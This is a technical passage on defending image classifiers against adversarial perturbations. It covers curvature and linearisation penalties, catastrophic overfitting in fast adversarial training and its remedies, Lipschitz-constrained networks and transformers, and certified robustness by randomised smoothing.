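Measuring a trained network shows how well a plane approximates the decision boundary near a few points. A designer who needs more can penalise nonlinearity during training, build the network from layers that can't increase distances, or average its output over random noise. The last two methods give provable guarantees, but neither guarantees that the boundary is nearly flat.

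### Penalising curvature

Adversarial training flattens the loss surface. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues wanted to know whether this flattening makes a network robust or is only a side effect, so they penalised curvature directly. Their method, CURE, fine-tunes a trained network to minimise

ℓ(x) + λ‖∇ℓ(x + hu) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²,

where ℓ is the training loss, λ is a weight, and u is the unit vector along the signs of the loss's gradient. For small h, the difference between the two gradients is h times the Hessian applied to u. Penalising all directions equally would take a backward pass for each one. Since only a few eigenvalues are large, and the gradient tends to point in strongly curved directions, CURE uses a single direction.

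On CIFAR-10, a normally trained wide residual network classified no images correctly under PGD, an attack that takes many small gradient steps and was allowed to change each pixel by up to 8 grey levels. After 20 epochs of CURE, the network classified 41.4 per cent correctly under attack, compared with 45.8 per cent for adversarial training. CURE reduced accuracy on unmodified images from 94.6 to 83.1 per cent. Its penalty needs two backward passes per update, while running a strong attack during adversarial training needs around ten. A gradient-free attack did no better than PGD, which suggests that CURE hadn't merely made the gradients useless to an attacker.

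The distance h determines the scale at which the penalty acts. The paper sets h = 1.5 and describes pixel values as running from 0 to 255. On that scale, h would change each pixel by 0.03 grey levels. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same h would change each pixel by about 7 grey levels, which is close to the attack's limit, so the researchers probably used that scale.

CURE flattens the loss, but this doesn't necessarily flatten the decision boundary, because training can also reduce the loss's curvature by lowering g without moving the boundary.

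### Penalising the linearisation error

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, penalise the error of the linear approximation over the whole range of allowed perturbations. Let E_ℓ(ε) be the largest linearisation error of the loss when each pixel can change by up to ε. For every such perturbation v,

|ℓ(x + v) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |v·∇ℓ(x)| + E_ℓ(ε),

so an attacker can't raise the loss much if both terms are small. Training therefore minimises

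ℓ(x) + λE_ℓ(ε) + μ|v*·∇ℓ(x)|,

where v* is the perturbation with the largest linearisation error that a short gradient search can find. The networks use softplus units because the method assumes a smooth loss.

Adversarial training with one or two attack steps produced CIFAR-10 networks with E_ℓ around 10 and zero accuracy under the strongest attack. With four or more steps, E_ℓ was around 0.1 and accuracy under that attack was about 46 per cent. Penalising E_ℓ alone gave 44.5 per cent with only a two-step search.

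The best CIFAR-10 network trained with the full penalty had 52.8 per cent accuracy under attack at 8 grey levels, compared with 37.6 per cent for a published CURE network under the same attack. On ImageNet at 4 grey levels, accuracy under attack was 47.0 per cent with the penalty and 39.7 per cent with adversarial training. Training with the penalty took 7 hours instead of 36 on the same number of processors. At 16 grey levels, the penalty gave no advantage. Accuracy was 6.1 per cent under attack and only 51.2 per cent on unmodified images.

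Part of the gain comes from a smaller slope. Because the cross-entropy loss has curvature of its own, a nearly linear loss also requires logits that change little. Apart from an approximation error, Qin and colleagues prove that, if p is the probability of the correct class,

|v·∇ℓ(x)| ≤ √(2E_ℓ(ε)/p).

With E_ℓ = 0.1 and p = 0.9, for example, the predicted change in the loss is at most 0.47.

Neither penalty guarantees anything about a new image, because the search for v* may miss the worst perturbation and training covers only the training images. If training succeeds, the boundary also lies outside the range the penalty covers, so the penalty doesn't directly limit how the boundary bends.

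### When one-step training destroys local linearity

The form of adversarial training that needs the least compute takes one step of the fast gradient sign method for each image, changing every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss, and trains on the result. This step is the worst perturbation if the gradient is constant over the allowed range. Otherwise, the network may become robust only to that one step.

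Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked such a failure, known as catastrophic overfitting, in a residual network trained on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8 grey levels. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1 per cent to zero, while accuracy under the one-step attack rose from 43.5 to 86.7 per cent. Gradient alignment, the average cosine between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the allowed range, fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch.

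A quadratic shows how both accuracies can be right. Let t be the distance along the attack direction as a fraction of the training radius, and suppose the margin is

f(t) = 1 − 6t + 6t².

The linear approximation at t = 0 predicts a margin of −5 at the full radius, but the true margin there is 1, the same as at the start. The margin is negative between t = 0.21 and t = 0.79. The one-step attack jumps over this interval, but an attack with smaller steps finds it. The linear estimate of the distance to the boundary is 0.17, close to the true value of 0.21, so the approximation can still be useful near the input even though it fails at the training radius.

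In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in a network trained at 8 grey levels. Its accuracy under the one-step attack was low at 2 grey levels and high again at 6.

The failure can occur even in a shallow network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it with a single convolutional layer of four filters, one of which had become an edge detector that amplifies noise. Its units were mostly off on a clean image, but a little random noise switched on nearly half of them. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. By contrast, a deep residual network's alignment was 0.85 at the start of training, as one might expect from the theorems on random weights.

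*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) gives evidence that a lower training loss does not explain why a network starts to break the linear approximation. Over 100 batches, PGD accuracy fell from 44 to 11 per cent, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73 to 80 per cent. Pan then interpolated from a running average of the weights, which stayed robust, to the current weights. After the collapse, moving along this path removed 69 to 77 per cent of the robustness, but the training loss stayed within 7.5 per cent of its starting level and was no lower at the end. The weights could therefore drift towards the collapse without lowering the loss, and training did little to push them back.

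### Remedies for the collapse

An early remedy was to start the one-step attack from a random point. Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that this helps mainly by shortening the perturbation, which improves the linear approximation. A step of 7 grey levels instead of 8, without a random start, gave 45.4 per cent accuracy, almost the same as the 45.6 per cent with a random start. At 10 grey levels, accuracy with the random start collapsed to zero.

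Their own remedy, GradAlign, adds the penalty

1 − cos(∇ℓ(x), ∇ℓ(x + η)),

where η is a random perturbation within the allowed range. Unlike CURE's penalty, it doesn't depend on the gradient's length, so a smaller slope alone can't reduce it. GradAlign prevented the collapse even at 32 grey levels, but it made training about three times slower. Sivashankar (2021), in *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting*, found in experiments on a simple network that high local linearity may be sufficient to prevent the collapse but isn't necessary.

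SORA adjusts the step length instead. Suppose the loss's slope along the attack direction is s at the start of a step of length t and s′ at the end. If the loss is quadratic and curves downwards, it peaks at

t/(1 − s′/s).

In the quadratic example, s′ = −s, so the formula gives half the training radius, which is exactly where the margin is lowest. SORA takes the slopes from gradients that training already computes, averages them over earlier batches, and varies the step randomly from pixel to pixel. On PathMNIST, a medical image dataset, it kept 35.5 per cent accuracy, while two earlier remedies, N-FGSM and AAER, kept less than 2 per cent. SORA almost always chose the maximum step on CIFAR-10 but kept adjusting the step on PathMNIST, so how far the linear approximation holds depends on the data as well as the training method.

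*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compares over twenty methods on CIFAR-10 with the same network and training schedule. The table gives average accuracy over three runs under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

| Training method | Accuracy under attack | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| One-step | 37.3% | 33 min |
| One-step with larger random noise (N-FGSM) | 47.8% | 32 min |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 94 min |
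| ELLE, a penalty on nonlinearity of the loss | 32.5% | 49 min |
| NuAT, a penalty on the change in logits under attack | 50.1% | 49 min |
| Multi-step, with averaged weights | 50.5% | 117 min |

Plain one-step training scores well above zero because the benchmark keeps each run's best checkpoint. ELLE penalizes nonlinearity, but this doesn't always prevent the collapse. The standard deviation of its scores was 25 points, which is what two runs near 47 per cent and one near 3 per cent would give.

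Later methods nearly match multi-step training with much less computation. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 49.6 per cent on the same benchmark for a variant with a noisy start and an extra consistency term. Pan resets the weights to their running average whenever robustness on held-out images drops sharply. This gave 50.5 per cent over four runs, none of which collapsed, whereas half the runs without resets did. Resets don't fix plain one-step training, where the running average drifts too. These accuracies measure the trained network's performance against known attacks, and none of the methods provides a proven value of L.

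### Layers that preserve length

If no layer increases the distance between two points, the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. But *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of such networks, stresses that a known constant is useful only if the certified distances are large. Scaling down an ordinary network's weights until each layer has norm 1 would shrink most directions at every layer and leave tiny margins.

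Orthogonal layers avoid this. If WᵀW = I, then ‖Wv‖ = ‖v‖ for every vector v. ReLU units would still lose length, because no gradient passes through a unit that is off. A sorting activation takes the units in pairs and puts the larger value first:

(a, b) → (max(a, b), min(a, b)).

It only reorders the numbers, so it preserves the gradient's length as well.

Suppose every hidden layer is square. Away from kinks, the derivative of all the hidden layers together is then an orthogonal matrix. If w_c and w_j are the output weights of classes c and j, the gradient of the difference between their scores has length

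‖w_c − w_j‖

everywhere, and this is exactly K. For output weights of length 1 at right angles to each other, K = √2. The product of the layers' norms, which is so loose for ordinary networks, gives the exact constant here.

With a constant slope, the certified distance m/K equals the true distance whenever a straight step down the gradient reaches the boundary before the gradient changes direction at a kink. The two distances can also be equal when the point itself lies on a kink. For f(x) = x₂ − |x₁|, the point (0, 1) has a certified distance of 0.71, which is its true distance from both arms of the V. For the upside-down V discussed earlier, the certified distance is shorter than the true one.

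Both certificates are valid even though no finite L exists at the corner, because the proof compares only the values of f at two points. But K ≤ 1 doesn't justify replacing the boundary with a plane, since even the snowflake can be the boundary of a function with K ≤ 1.

Fixing K also ensures that when training increases a margin, it increases the certified distance. An ordinary network can double its margins by doubling its output weights, but this also doubles K, so the certified distance doesn't change.

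An optimiser can keep a layer's weight matrix W orthogonal by adjusting a matrix A with Aᵀ = −A and setting W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes that such reparametrisations add little computation to training. Certifying an image takes one pass through the network.

The main drawback of Lipschitz networks has been lower accuracy, especially on large datasets. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) update the orthogonal matrices directly, replace convolutions with shifts of features across the image, and use an activation based on the absolute value, whose slope is always 1 or −1. They report the best clean and certified accuracy to date on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. On ImageNet, they scaled the design to between one and two billion parameters and improved certified accuracy at distance 1 by up to 8 percentage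 points over earlier Lipschitz networks.

The network itself satisfies the bound on K, so the guarantee doesn't depend on an altered version of it. But a designer has to build and train the network this way from the start, and a network with sorting or absolute-value units still has kinks.

### Transformers with an enforced constant

Standard dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant, so a Lipschitz transformer needs different components as well as limits on its weights. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, 2025) describes language models whose Lipschitz bound holds throughout training. Switching the optimiser from AdamW to Muon, whose updates have a fixed spectral norm, gave the same performance with a smaller Lipschitz bound.

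A small model with a Lipschitz bound below 2 reached 60 per cent accuracy on held-out Shakespeare text. A model with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 reached 21 per cent accuracy on internet text, compared with 39.4 per cent for an unconstrained baseline. Matching the baseline's accuracy raised the bound to 10²⁶⁴. The true Lipschitz constant K may be far smaller, but that bound is too large to give a useful certificate. The constrained models did, however, train without layer normalisation and other common stabilising measures.

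Some image models are designed for certification. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) cites LipShiFT, a shift-based vision transformer, and a transformer with 1-Lipschitz self-attention.

### Averaging over Gaussian noise

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names Lipschitz networks and randomised smoothing as the leading ways to certify Euclidean distances. Smoothing works with any base classifier. Let h(x) be 1 where the base classifier outputs class c and 0 elsewhere, and let

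p(x) = E[h(x + σz)],

where z consists of d independent standard normal numbers. The smoothed classifier outputs the class that is most likely under this noise.

However jagged h is, p is smooth, because moving x only shifts the bell curve that weights the average. For a unit vector u, let Z = u·z, which is a standard normal number. Differentiating the Gaussian density gives

u·∇p = E[h·Z]/σ and uᵀ(∇²p)u = E[h·(Z² − 1)]/σ²,

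with h evaluated at x + σz. The first expression is largest if h = 1 exactly where Z > 0, and the second if h = 1 exactly where |Z| > 1. Since the opposite choices give the same values with a minus sign,

‖∇p‖ ≤ 1/(σ√(2π)) ≈ 0.40/σ and ‖∇²p‖ ≤ 2φ(1)/σ² ≈ 0.48/σ²,

where φ is the standard normal density. With two classes, f = p − 1/2 has the right signs, so these are valid values of K and L for any base classifier.

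They don't give a lower limit on g. If the base classifier alternates between two labels in a fine checkerboard pattern, p is close to 1/2 and its gradient is close to zero everywhere. Even at the steepest possible boundary point, where g = 0.40/σ, the guaranteed tangent-ball radius g/L is only 0.82σ.

### The certified distance

The bound m/K with K = 0.40/σ wastes information, because p can't fall that steeply when it is close to 1. For a given p, the expression E[h·Z] is largest if h = 1 on the share p of noise vectors with the largest Z. This gives

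‖∇p‖ ≤ φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The derivative of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), so the function σΦ⁻¹(p) has a slope of at most 1. It is zero where p = 1/2. Using it as the margin, with K = 1, gives

r ≥ σΦ⁻¹(p).

The certificate is exact if the base classifier's boundary is a plane. With more than two classes, *Position* (2025) gives it as (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)), where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the top class and the runner-up.

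For example, if σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the certified distance is 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16, while the constant K would give only 0.61. The noise is much larger than the certified distance, with a typical length of 28 for d = 3,072. The base classifier therefore has to recognise heavily corrupted images, and it often needs training on noisy images to do so.

Second-order certificates also use the gradient of p. The bound σΦ⁻¹(p) allows for a correct class that fills a half-space, which makes p fall as fast as possible. A smaller gradient rules that case out. If the gradient is zero, the worst case is a slab centred on the input, and the certified distance increases as follows:

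| p | From p alone | With a zero gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25σ | 0.68σ |
| 0.9 | 1.28σ | 1.64σ |
| 0.99 | 2.33σ | 2.58σ |

These are the largest possible gains, and they require a reliable upper limit on the gradient's length, which is hard to get from samples in high dimensions. With 100,000 samples and d = 3,072, a plain average estimates the gradient with an error of about 0.17/σ, six times the steepest possible slope at p = 0.99. Averaging only over the noisy copies with a wrong label reduces the error to about 0.018/σ.

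### The cost of sampling

An analyst can't compute p exactly for a deep network, so they estimate a lower bound from noisy copies of the input. The number of copies limits the certified distance, even when every copy gets the same label. At 99.9 per cent confidence, the distance can be at most 2.46σ with 1,000 copies and 3.81σ with 100,000. Certifying 5σ would take about 24 million copies.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) says that certifying one input usually takes tens of thousands of passes through the network. It replaces most of the sampling with calculations on the output probabilities, and reports that this cuts the computation almost tenfold without training on noisy images. *RRISE* (2026) describes methods that stop sampling early or use fewer samples on easy inputs, and proposes a second model that predicts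 the certified distance. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) also replaces the full certificate with something faster to compute, but its guarantee is marginal: it holds on average over inputs, so an attacker who can choose the input may find an exception.

In another line of work, which includes *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), the noise level σ depends on the input. The derivation above requires the same σ at x and at x + v, so these methods also need a proof that σ is constant near x.

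Only the averaged classifier has these values of K and L, and the base network is as rough as before. A deployed system takes a vote over a finite number of noisy copies instead of computing the exact average, so its label is random close to the boundary. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies, the estimate of p varies by about 0.0016 between repetitions. A HopSkipJumpAttack probe of length 0.00018 typically changes p by less than 0.000003, so near the boundary the two labels are almost equally likely. A label-only attacker therefore has to use much longer probes against the deployed system.
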